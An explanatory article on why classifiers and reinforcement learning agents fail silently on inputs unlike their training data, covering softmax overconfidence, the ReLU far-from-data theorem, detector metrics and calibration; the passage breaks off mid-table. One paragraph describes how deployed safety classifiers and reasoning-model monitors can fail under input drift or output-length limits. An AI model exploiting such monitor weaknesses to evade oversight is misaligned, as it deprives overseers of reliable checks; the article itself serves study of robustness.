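# Silent failure of classifiers and reinforcement learning agents on inputs unlike their training data

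## What counts as a silent failure

A classifier is a program that assigns each input a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "pneumonia" or "clear" for a chest X-ray. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that chooses a series of actions, having learned by trial and error which ones bring a numerical reward. Both return an output for every input, and nothing in their basic design makes them stop when an input looks unlike everything in their training data. A cat-and-dog classifier will label a photograph of a fox "cat" or "dog".

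A classifier fails silently when the answer it is forced to give is wrong and nothing about the answer shows it. Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) that classifiers often "fail silently by providing high-confidence predictions while being woefully incorrect", and later work on the problem has kept the phrase.

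A failure is silent when the output is wrong, the system treats it as reliable by acting on it or passing it along without reservation, and no software check or human reviewer reports a problem. Suppose a network misreads a scan. The failure is silent if the network gives its reading a high confidence score and the reading goes straight into the patient's file. It is not silent if the score is low and the hospital's software sends low-scoring scans to a radiologist. Only the first of the three conditions concerns the model alone, so the same network can make the same mistake silently in one product and not in another.

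Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe the usual arrangement for image classifiers, in which the system accepts a prediction automatically if the model's confidence clears a threshold and abstains otherwise. This catches errors only if confidence tends to be low when the answer is wrong. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, distinguish two parts of preventing silent failures, making fewer wrong predictions and catching the ones that remain, and a system can be good at one but poor at the other.

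### Training data and deployment data

The training distribution is the range of inputs, with their frequencies, from which a model's training examples came. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) call it p0, and call the distribution the model meets in use p*. The error rate on a held-out test set is a fair estimate of the error rate in deployment if the two distributions are the same, but may mean very little if they differ. Amodei and colleagues compare this to a contract in software design, since most machine learning systems are guaranteed to work only if p0 and p* are identical, which is hard to check and rarely true.

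An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is drawn from a different distribution than the training examples, through either covariate shift or semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the input distribution p*(x) differs from the training distribution p0(x), but the relation between an input x and its correct label y, p(y|x), stays the same. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of a classifier trained on photographs of dogs on grass and then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label is still "dog", which the model has. Under semantic shift, the input belongs to a class for which the model has no label, as when the cat-and-dog classifier is shown the fox. A better model could classify the dog in the raincoat correctly, but no model with only the labels "cat" and "dog" can classify the fox correctly, so the only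 correct response is to decline.

The formal definitions of semantic shift don't match the examples exactly. Tamang and colleagues define it as any change in p(y|x), which would also include cases where the categories stay the same but their meanings change. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, add that p(x) must stay fixed, although introducing fox photographs changes p(x) too. They also point out that standard large benchmarks mix the two shifts. For example, testing a classifier trained on objects with photographs of places changes both the classes and the look of the pictures. Most research on OOD detection tests semantic shift in a narrower sense, where the input has no correct label on the list, and this is the sense that matters for silent failure.

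Semantic shift also comes in degrees. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears. A meerkat is a near OOD input because it is an unknown class but still an animal in a natural setting, while a photograph of a house number is a far OOD input because it is unrelated to the task. Benchmarks make a similar distinction. For models trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists datasets of species and objects outside those categories as near, and datasets of textures, handwritten digits and house numbers as far. *DisCoPatch* (2025) adds corrupted versions of familiar images as a separate test. Jaeger and colleagues think the word "near" is misleading, and they have a point, because a breed of ape missing from the training set is even nearer than a meerkat.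 Such cases are probably more common in practice, but researchers seldom test OOD detectors on them.

A classifier can also be right about an unfamiliar input. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, distinguishes harmful shift, where accuracy drops, from benign shift, where accuracy holds or improves. If the classifier labels the dog in the raincoat "dog", the shift has not caused a failure.

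### Logits, softmax and confidence

The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit. Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_C))

where z_i is the logit for class i and C is the number of classes. Take three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's answer is the first class and its confidence, meaning the largest softmax probability, is 0.67. Because the three numbers must sum to one, no share is left over for "none of these".

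Softmax exponentiates the logits, so small differences between them become large differences between probabilities. Raising the first logit from 2 to 3 increases the confidence from 0.67 to 0.84. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute many high-confidence errors to this exponential, and report that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. They conclude that a softmax probability alone is a poor guide to how likely the answer is to be right. But wrong answers and OOD inputs tended to get lower confidence than correct answers, so a confidence threshold can help detect them.

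### Policies and value estimates

An agent outputs actions rather than labels. Its policy is a learned rule that maps an observation, such as a camera frame or a set of sensor readings, to an action. Many agents also compute a value estimate, a prediction of the total reward that will follow from a state or an action. A high value estimate is not the same as high confidence, because it doesn't indicate how reliable the prediction is. An agent that misreads its surroundings can compute a high value for a disastrous action.

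Abstaining is also harder for an agent. A classifier can return nothing and wait for a human, but an agent in the middle of a task has to act at every step, and even standing still is an action. Amodei and colleagues note that suddenly stopping may not be passive at all if a robot is carrying a heavy box. Engineers can replace the policy's choice with a fixed one, as with the hard-coded collision avoidance the same paper describes for a robot helicopter, but only for dangers they foresee.

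### The problem as Amodei and colleagues stated it

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed robustness to distributional change as one of five practical research problems about accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. Developers have plenty of labelled data from p0 and little or none from p*. The model should often perform well on p*, and it should "know" when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. A model counts as knowing this if some signal, available at the time, separates its bad outputs from its good ones. A model that performs poorly on p* but raises a flag each time has missed the first part of the goal without failing silently.

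The paper's examples include most of what later research has studied. The first is a speech recognition system trained on clean recordings, which will do badly on noisy ones "yet often be highly confident in its erroneous classifications". Some of the authors had seen this happen in their own systems. The other examples were hypothetical at the time.

Newer speech systems do better but still have the problem. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, tested a medium-sized English version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on 400 sentences at 29 levels of background noise. On clean and moderately noisy speech, the confidence scores were reasonable. Accuracy began to fall quickly once the noise was louder than the voice, but for a while the scores fell with it. In heavier noise, the scores no longer tracked accuracy. Over the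 noisiest part of the range, about 11% of all tokens (words or pieces of words) were wrong and had a confidence above 0.7. Huo and colleagues then trained a small add-on to spot and lower such scores, which cut the figure to 6.6%. This is progress on an experiment Amodei and colleagues had proposed, but the add-on was trained on speech at the same noise levels used in the test, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle a kind of noise nobody anticipated.

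The clearest example in speech recognition is a recording without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Barański and colleagues in which a larger Whisper model produced text for 40.3% of such recordings, often stock phrases of the kind found in subtitles. A reader who has only the transcript has no obvious way to tell that nobody spoke.

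In the medical example, a classifier gives a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that the software's safeguard, flagging cases for human inspection, never triggers.

Two of the examples concern agents. In the first, a cleaning robot has learned on factory floors that harsh chemicals work well, and uses them in an office. Or it encounters pets in the office for the first time and tries to wash them with soap. In the second, an agent managing a power grid wrongly but confidently perceives that a region is short of power. It concludes that the region urgently needs more and that an overload is unlikely, and it overloads the grid. The grid error is hard to detect because the same misperception corrupts both the choice of action and the estimate of its danger, so comparing the two would not reveal it.

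A safety check can itself be a trained model. The paper's example is a robot that, before moving, checks whether its visual system classifies a route as clear. If the scene is far enough from the training data, the check can fail along with the rest of the system, and so meet the third condition for a silent failure instead of preventing one. Many companies already use a check of this kind, a safety classifier placed between a language model and its users to screen for harmful content. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) cites evidence that a small drift in the numbers such a classifier receives can make its accuracy collapse while its confidence stays high. The same paper describes a simpler failure in monitors that are reasoning models, which write out hidden working before they answer. Under a tight limit on output length, the working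 can use up the whole allowance before the monitor produces a valid safety score.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the matter

Operators can monitor the inputs and measure how far p* has drifted from p0. Under covariate shift, they can try to correct for the drift with importance weighting. Each training example gets the weight p*(x)/p0(x), so an example of a kind of input three times as common in deployment as in training counts three times. The weighted examples then give an estimate of the error rate on p*. Amodei and colleagues note that this estimate becomes wildly unstable unless the two distributions are close. Their deeper objection is that the method assumes p(y|x) has not changed, which operators cannot test with the data at hand.

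A made-up medical test shows why. In training, half of 1,000 patients are sick. A marker reads high in 90% of the sick and in 20% of the healthy, so 550 patients have a high reading, of whom 450 are sick. The classifier calls every high reading "sick" and every low one "healthy". In deployment, 1,000 new patients arrive, and 270 of them have a high reading. Two stories fit that number exactly:

| | Readings mean what they did before | The disease has become rarer |
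|---|---|---|
| High readings | 270 | 270 |
| High readings that are truly sick | about 221 (82%) | 90 (33%) |
| Total errors per 1,000 patients | about 130 | 190 |

The left-hand column shows covariate shift. In the right-hand column, only 100 of the 1,000 patients are sick, and the marker still reads high in 90% of the sick and 20% of the healthy. The inputs, the classifier's outputs and its confidence scores are identical in the two columns, so distinguishing them requires a set of deployment patients with known diagnoses.

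Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even with perfect knowledge of the labelled training distribution and of the deployment inputs, nobody can find a classifier's accuracy in deployment without assumptions strong enough to determine p*(y|x). Any method that estimates accuracy correctly under one kind of shift will get some other kind wrong. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) likewise concludes that checking such an assumption requires labels from both the training and deployment data, and *When to Trust a PFN* still lists a change in p(y|x) as undetectable without such labels.

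Monitoring can still help despite this limit on guarantees. Garg and colleagues proposed a simple method that predicts accuracy from the share of deployment inputs on which the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. On a range of image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but it worked because the shifts in those benchmarks happened to suit it. Collecting fresh labels would remove the guesswork, but Garg and colleagues call the cost prohibitive, particularly if p* keeps changing.

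### How researchers score a detector

Because errors can't be identified without labels, much of the research tries to detect inputs that are unlike the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. Most papers on these detectors report the same two numbers.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen OOD input as stranger than a randomly chosen in-distribution input. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC measures only ranking, so it can be high even when a classifier is far too confident on OOD inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel used plain confidence to separate ordinary test images from photographs of scenes, for a classifier with ten classes. The AUROC was 0.95, but the average confidence on the scenes was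 still 72%.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of normal inputs pass. The name stands for false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. It confuses newcomers because "positive" here means normal, as *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) explains. An FPR95 of 30% means that 300 of every 1,000 OOD inputs pass, so a lower value is better.

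Neither number depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose 100 inputs in 100,000 are OOD and the FPR95 is 30%. The detector catches 70 of them but also flags about 5,000 normal inputs, so nearly all of its alarms are false.

Jaeger and colleagues criticize the usual tests for measuring whether a detector can identify outliers, when the stated purpose is to find out whether the classifier is wrong. Under these tests, a detector gets credit for accepting an ordinary image that the classifier has mislabelled. *TrustLoRA* (2025) sets a target that matches the purpose, which is to accept an input only if it belongs to a known class and the classifier has labelled it correctly. Everything else should be rejected, including inputs from new classes and mislabelled inputs from known classes that look unfamiliar.

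### Ordinary errors, poor calibration and attacks

Classifiers also make mistakes on inputs from the training distribution, perhaps because an image is ambiguous or the model fits the data badly. These errors can be silent too, if the classifier's confidence is high and nobody checks the prediction. But a test set measures how often they happen. An operator who knows that 2% of accepted predictions are wrong can decide whether to tolerate that rate or add a second check. The operator has no such figure for inputs from outside the training distribution, and the documentation may still give the 2% figure.

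Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together. A model is calibrated if its predictions at 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Calibration is useful, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for catching errors. A model with 80% confidence on every input that was right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would be useless for identifying its errors. For this reason, Jaeger and colleagues treat calibration and failure detection as separate tasks.

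Good calibration on familiar data does not carry over to unfamiliar data. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared older image classifiers with three newer ones and found that the newer ones were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, contrary to the usual finding of overconfidence. Distribution shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy. This made the older models more overconfident, but it partly offset the newer models' underconfidence, so they looked better calibrated on corrupted images than on clean ones. Standard corrections, which engineers fit on familiar data, greatly improved calibration on that data but could make it worse elsewhere. For one of the newer models, every correction tried left calibration worse than no correction under the two heaviest levels of corruption.

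The last related problem is deliberate attack. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model fail. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) classifies these as covariate shift, which fits the definition because the correct label has not changed. Amodei and colleagues separate accidents from attacks, which seems more useful for silent failure. Unlike a fox that wanders into the frame, an attacker searches for the classifier's weaknesses and can also search for inputs that get past the detector. A detector's score on foxes and house numbers is therefore no evidence that it would stop an attacker.

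## How the output layer produces high confidence far from the training data

A classifier's confidence depends only on the gaps between its logits. With two classes, a gap of 7 gives 99.9% confidence. Training shapes these gaps on inputs like the training examples but does not directly constrain them elsewhere. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for ReLU networks, a very common type, multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings the confidence as close to 1 as one likes. The proof uses only the softmax formula and the structure of these networks.

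### Why a ReLU network is piecewise affine

Each unit in a neural network takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result. In a ReLU network, this function is the rectified linear unit, max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The last layer does not apply this function, and its outputs are called logits.

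For a given input, some units output zero and the rest pass on their sums unchanged. While this on-off pattern stays the same, the network only takes weighted sums of weighted sums, so each logit is an affine function of the input, meaning a weighted sum of the input numbers, with fixed weights, plus a constant.

Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units, A = max(0, x − 1) and B = max(0, 3 − x), and one of its logits is 2A + B. Below x = 1, only B is on and the logit is 3 − x. Between 1 and 3, both units are on and the logit is x + 1. Above 3, only A is on and the logit is 2x − 2. The graph is three straight lines joined at x = 1 and x = 3, and the last one continues forever.

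With more inputs, the points where units switch on or off form boundaries that split the input space into flat-sided regions. Each logit is affine within each region, which makes it a piecewise affine function. The number of regions is finite because a network's units have finitely many on-off patterns. Hein and colleagues note that convolutional layers, residual connections and the usual pooling operations keep the logits piecewise affine, so many image classifiers have this property too.

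### Why the confidence tends to 1

As a factor α grows, the points αx for an input x trace a ray, a straight line leading away from the origin. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it, so a ray that leaves a region cannot return. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the logit of class k is

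z_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k is the row of weights for class k in the region, v_k · x is the weighted sum of the inputs, and a_k is a constant. The gap between classes k and j is α(v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j). The first part grows in proportion to α and the second part stays fixed, so the class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of all the others at a steady rate. Its softmax probability is

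1 / (1 + sum over the other classes j of e^(−gap between k and j))

Every term in the sum shrinks towards zero, and the probability tends to 1.

With two classes and a gap of 0.5α, the confidence is 0.62 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 20. It rises because the input gets larger, even though the input is no better an example of the class.

The theorem's only condition is that no two classes have identical weight rows within any region. Under this condition, for almost every input x and every ε > 0, there is a factor α and a class k for which the confidence in k at αx is at least 1 − ε, and this confidence tends to 1 as α goes to infinity. "Almost every" excludes only the directions in which two leading classes tie exactly. If two leading classes had identical rows, the gap between their outputs would stay constant as α grew, and neither class's confidence would approach 1. Hein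 and colleagues consider identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, unless its output is constant anyway, and they knew of no way to produce them on purpose.

### Measurements on small images

Hein and colleagues trained a classifier on each of four standard collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street), and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (animals and objects in 10 and 100 classes). For images of random noise, they searched for the smallest factor by which they could multiply the pixel values to produce a confidence of 99.9%. They found such a factor for every image. The median was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN.

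Most of the enlarged images were invalid because their pixel values exceeded the maximum an image file can hold. When Hein and colleagues clipped the values to the allowed range, confidence was still above 95% on about 99% or more of the images. At a factor of 28, clipping leaves about 96% of the pixel values at the maximum, so the image is nearly plain white. That is a strange input for a house-number classifier, but an overexposed camera could produce it.

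They also tried to fix the problem by training on noise. Half of each training batch was ordinary images and half was smoothed noise, on which the classifier was trained to spread its probability evenly over all classes. A stronger version searched near each noise image for the variant that produced the highest confidence and trained on that variant instead. The table gives the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 classifier, which would be 0.10 if it spread its probability evenly.

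| Images shown | Ordinary training | Noise added | Most confident noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The gain on house numbers is large, considering that the classifier had never seen one, and accuracy did not fall. But training the classifier to give low confidence on noise did not change its confidence on CIFAR-100, whose images show animals and objects in natural settings, much like the training images.

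Noise training did not remove the effect in the theorem either. The stronger version raised the median factor from 8.1 to 45 for CIFAR-10 and left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100. For the digit classifier, it raised the factor from 1.5 to about 3 × 10^15, which is large enough to solve the problem in practice. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern with outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure about a separate set of unfamiliar examples. In a small two-class problem, confidence fell just outside the data and then rose again farther out.

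### Why temperature scaling and a reject option fail

Temperature scaling is a common correction for overconfidence. It divides every logit by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / (e^(z_1/T) + … + e^(z_C/T))

A temperature T above 1 narrows the gaps between the logits and lowers the confidence. In the example above, T = 10 turns the gap of 0.5α into 0.05α, so the confidence reaches 0.99995 at α = 200 instead of α = 20. Engineers usually choose T once, on familiar data, and for any fixed T the confidence still approaches 1 as α grows.

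A reject option, which makes the classifier abstain at low confidence, cannot catch inputs that are far away in the sense of the theorem, because they receive the highest confidence the classifier ever gives. Adding a class for "none of these" does not reliably solve this, because its logit is also affine in the last region. The classifier chooses this class only along rays where the class's weights give the largest sum, and Rashid and colleagues note that nothing guarantees this.

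Their own method fixes the extra class by computing its logit from the squares of the network's features, with weights that are always positive. If the features grow in proportion to α, the ordinary logits grow at the same rate but the extra one grows like α², so it must eventually exceed them. They proved that the original classes can then never reach a confidence arbitrarily close to 1 on far-away inputs, and that for ReLU networks the extra class eventually has the highest confidence along almost every ray. However, α may have to be large before this happens. For example, a logit of 0.1α² stays below one of 5α until α = 50. For inputs closer to the data, the method relies on training the extra class with unfamiliar examples, as outlier exposure does.

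### Classifiers whose logits stay bounded

Radial-basis networks avoid the problem without any extra class. Their logits are sums of bumps, one centred on each training example:

z_k(x) = sum over training examples l of c_kl · e^(−γ · (distance from x to x_l)²)

where c_kl is a learned weight and γ sets how quickly the bumps fade. Far from every training example, all the bumps are close to zero. The logits are then nearly equal, and softmax gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues worked out how far is far enough. With ten classes, γ = 1 and weights that differ by at most 10 in total between any two classes, every probability lies between 0.09 and 0.11 once the nearest training example is about 2.2 units away. They called finding a comparable guarantee for a class of neural networks "a very important open problem".

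Layer normalisation, a standard component of many networks, gives a weaker guarantee. It rescales the numbers in a layer to a fixed average and spread, so later layers receive bounded inputs however large the original input was. Rashid and colleagues point out that this prevents confidence from tending all the way to 1. Batch normalisation, a similar component, does not do this, because it rescales by statistics from the training data, so a very large input remains very large.

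In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied infinitely wide networks trained to convergence by gradient descent to predict a number. They proved that without layer normalisation, some training sets lead to predictions that grow without limit far from the data, but that a single normalisation layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected prediction bounded for every training set. In their experiments, the predictions of small ReLU networks without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line, while those of networks with it levelled off.

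The proof depends on the training process. Ziomek and colleagues also showed that no single bound covers all the weight settings that fit the training data equally well, even with layer normalisation. A classifier with bounded logits can still be overconfident. If the bound allows two logits to differ by 7, the classifier can be 99.9% confident about an input unlike its training data.

### Inputs with no upper limit

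The theorem concerns inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values are bounded, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, so the theorem does not explain the confidence of 0.80 on house numbers. It applies more directly to quantities such as time, distance or energy.

In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Blaser and Buanes (2025) tested six classification methods on artificial data with two unbounded inputs. Most of the data lay within 30 units of the centre, and the test points lay as far as 1,000 units away. Four of the methods were neural networks designed to report their own uncertainty, including an ensemble, which averages several separately trained networks. All six methods were reasonably well calibrated on familiar data. On the distant points, most of the ReLU networks gave probabilities close to 1 and reported almost no uncertainty. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that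 here used the same kind of functions that fade with distance as a radial-basis network, gave probabilities of about 0.5 and reported high uncertainty.

The networks in the ensemble usually agreed with one another, so disagreement between networks, a popular sign of unfamiliar input, may fail to reveal it. Replacing ReLU with tanh, a function that levels off in both directions, helped in only some runs. On one of the two datasets, the extreme probabilities in the outer part of the data were nearly correct, so the networks could be right there without evidence.

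*Exactness at Inference* (2026), by Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, argues that a ReLU network extrapolates correctly if the true relationship is piecewise affine and all of its bends lie within the training data. Such a network can learn |x| from a range that includes zero and continue it correctly at any distance, but it cannot do this for x². The paper also reports that networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, behave much the same way. One such network, trained on x² between −3 and 3, returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct answer is 40,000. A single GELU unit flattens out on one side, but the outputs of 14 of 15 trained networks grew without limit on both sides because the networks combined units facing in both directions.

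In *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression*, Hoffmann and Klein (2026) trained a model to classify a person as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease, based on a brain scan, a point in time and the person's earlier records. The training data came from 2005 to 2008, and the hardest tests used scans from 2016 or later of people in the same study. The time input has no upper limit, and they proved that a ReLU classifier with a single fixed set of weights becomes overconfident as this input increases.

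Hoffmann and Klein's remedy is Bayesian inference over the last layer, which replaces its fixed weights with a range of plausible ones and averages the resulting probabilities. If plausible weights favour different classes far from the data, the average probability for each class stays below 1. They report substantially better long-term predictions than with fixed weights, with little loss of performance on familiar data. However, the long-term tests were small, with 92 observations of 42 people in one and 11 observations of 11 people in the other.

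### What happens with strange images

The theorem does not establish whether confidence is high on inputs of bounded size, and measured confidence on such inputs varies considerably across networks and types of input. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier, a small GELU network, had an average confidence of 91% on random noise, 83% on another kind of noise, and 92% on printed letters. The digit classifier of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of only 46% on their smoothed noise.

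Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions generally moved towards a constant as the test data became easier to tell apart from the training data. This constant is the prediction that minimises the average training loss for a model that ignores its input. For a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data. With ten equally common classes, predictions would therefore become less confident as they moved towards a probability of 0.1 for each class. The study covered eight datasets of images and text, and both convolutional networks and transformers.

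Kang and colleagues propose that, during training, a network's weights come to respond to a limited set of patterns. A strange input matches these patterns poorly, so its features shrink from layer to layer, and the output depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds. In a trained network, those constants alone produce something close to the best prediction possible without using the input. They observed the shrinkage in classifiers shown rotated digits, noisy photographs, and sketches of familiar objects. The theoretical part of their explanation assumes inputs of limited size, so it does not contradict the theorem of Hein and colleagues.

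Images altered by an attacker were an exception, producing larger features than the originals and predictions farther from the constant. A network that estimated age from photographs of faces behaved as expected on blurred images but predicted higher ages for images with scattered bright and dark specks. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network treated the uneven texture as wrinkles.

Reverting to a constant prediction on unfamiliar inputs is safe only if that prediction is a safe answer. Suppose 95% of the scans used to train a screening system are healthy. The best constant prediction is "healthy" with a confidence of 0.95, so a system that reverts to it will confidently label an unfamiliar scan healthy, even if the patient is ill. A model that predicts a number may revert to the average. Rocha and colleagues consider this more dangerous in some respects than a prediction that grows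 without bound, because nobody will find the average suspicious.

Kang and colleagues show how to make the constant prediction cautious. They trained a model to predict the reward for each possible choice, with 1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong class and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a model that falls back on averages will abstain. As the images became less like the training data, this model abstained more often and received more reward than an ordinary classifier, which almost never abstained. They did not expect it to beat the best existing methods, and they could not say in advance which kinds of unfamiliar input would make the model fall back on averages.

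### How much of the problem is extrapolation

Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) note in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that softmax confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.99, even though researchers often say it is meaningless away from the training data. Pearce et al. argue that pictures of two-dimensional toy problems have misled people. With only two inputs, the most obvious way to make an outlier is to enlarge a training example, as the theorem does. A network with two inputs also has few patterns to detect, so it cannot filter out unfamiliar ones.

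To test the filtering idea, Pearce and colleagues shrank images of handwritten digits to 9 by 9 black or white pixels and trained a network on them. They then gave it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy, but all of them contained traces of digits.

They also estimated how much each cause contributes to failures. They trained a standard image classifier on each of five datasets, using the other four as unfamiliar data, and compared softmax confidence with a score based on how common an input's final features were in training. When this score detected unfamiliar inputs that softmax confidence missed, they attributed the errors to the softmax layer, mainly to its extrapolation. They attributed the remaining errors to feature overlap, where an unfamiliar image produces the same final features as a familiar one. On average, the softmax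 layer lowered AUROC by 4.2 points (out of 100) and overlap lowered it by 7.4.

The main cause differed between the datasets in these averages. The softmax layer accounted for most of the loss on the two simplest, handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. Overlap was the larger cause on the other three, and on CIFAR-100 it accounted for 17.5 points, against 2.0 for the softmax layer. The overlap figure may be too high, because it includes any error made by the second score itself. Both causes nearly disappeared in networks first trained on a large general image collection, but those networks were tested on telling apart subjects as different as satellite images, flowers and pets. Pearce and colleagues caution that softmax confidence may work less well on unfamiliar data closer to the task.

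### When each account applies

The three accounts fit together once the logit is split into a size and a direction. Ignoring its constant, which is usually small, the logit of class i is

z_i = |h| · |w_i| · cos θ_i

where h is the list of final features, w_i is the list of weights for class i, |h| and |w_i| are their lengths, and θ_i is the angle between them. Pearce and colleagues point out that the length of h acts like a temperature in reverse. If the features double in length while their direction stays the same, every gap doubles, just as it would if someone halved T.

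Scaling up an input to a ReLU network eventually makes the feature vector grow in a fixed direction, so the confidence rises towards 1. This explanation applies to classifiers that take in a date, a distance or a sensor reading with no upper limit, unless something in the network bounds the features. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about runaway extrapolation to networks that predict unbounded numbers, because softmax outputs cannot exceed 1. This cap on the outputs does not prevent overconfidence in a classifier, since the logits can still grow indefinitely and keep the probability at its maximum.

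An image or text with unfamiliar content tends to produce a shorter feature vector, as Kang and colleagues found, or a mix of features that matches no class well. Confidence then usually falls, so a confidence threshold can catch many of these inputs if the classes were about equally common in training.

Neither account covers an unfamiliar image whose final features have the same length and direction as those of a known class. The classifier assigns that class high confidence even though the softmax layer is not extrapolating, and no score computed from the final features alone can distinguish the image from a real member of the class.

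## Why new objects resemble known classes inside the network

An unfamiliar image can produce the same final features as a known class because training does not require a network to compute anything that distinguishes the two. A network can learn to separate cats from trucks perfectly without computing anything that separates cats from dogs. Given an image of a dog, it may then compute the features of a cat and label the image "cat" as confidently as it labels real cats.

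### The closed label set

A classifier has a closed list of labels, which its developers fix before training and which does not grow during use. Bendale (2016), in *Towards Open Set*, observed that the vast majority of recognition systems assume all categories are known beforehand. But new categories keep appearing in the real world. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, give as examples the new species that biologists discover every year and new road vehicles such as hoverboards and electric unicycles.

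Softmax divides all the probability among the listed classes, so each output is the probability of a class given that the input belongs to one of them. Suppose the best possible judgement of a blurry photograph is 98% aeroplane, 1.5% cat and 0.5% dog. A cat-and-dog classifier has to leave out the aeroplane and scale the remaining 2% up to 100%, which gives 75% cat and 25% dog. That is the correct answer to the question its developers trained it on, so more photographs of cats and dogs would not change it.

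*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "label uncertainty", which is doubt about which known label is right, from "OOD uncertainty", which is doubt about whether the input comes from the training distribution. Training on the known classes teaches a network to estimate only label uncertainty.

### Which features training keeps

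Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, expects a classifier to remove information from an image until only what it needs to name the class is left. Naming one of k classes takes about log₂ k bits, so one bit is enough for "cat" or "dog" and ten are enough for a thousand categories, while a photograph contains far more. Recognising a new class seems to require some of the removed information, because it depends on which images are common, p(x), and a classifier learns only p(y|x).

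This is an expectation about what training tends to do. Real networks keep more information than they need to tell the training classes apart, and nothing forces them to discard it, but training does not reward them for keeping it.

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cat-and-dog classifier that is shown an aeroplane. To add made-up numbers to their example, suppose the network has learned two features. P measures pointed, triangular shapes, which are typical of a cat's ears, and L measures long, drooping shapes, which are typical of a dog's. The cat logit is 3P and the dog logit is 3L.

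| Image | P | L | Cat logit | Dog logit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 1.5 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 98% cat |
| Typical dog | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 98% dog |
| Aeroplane from the side | 1.4 | 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.3 | 98% cat |
| Aeroplane from the front | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% each |

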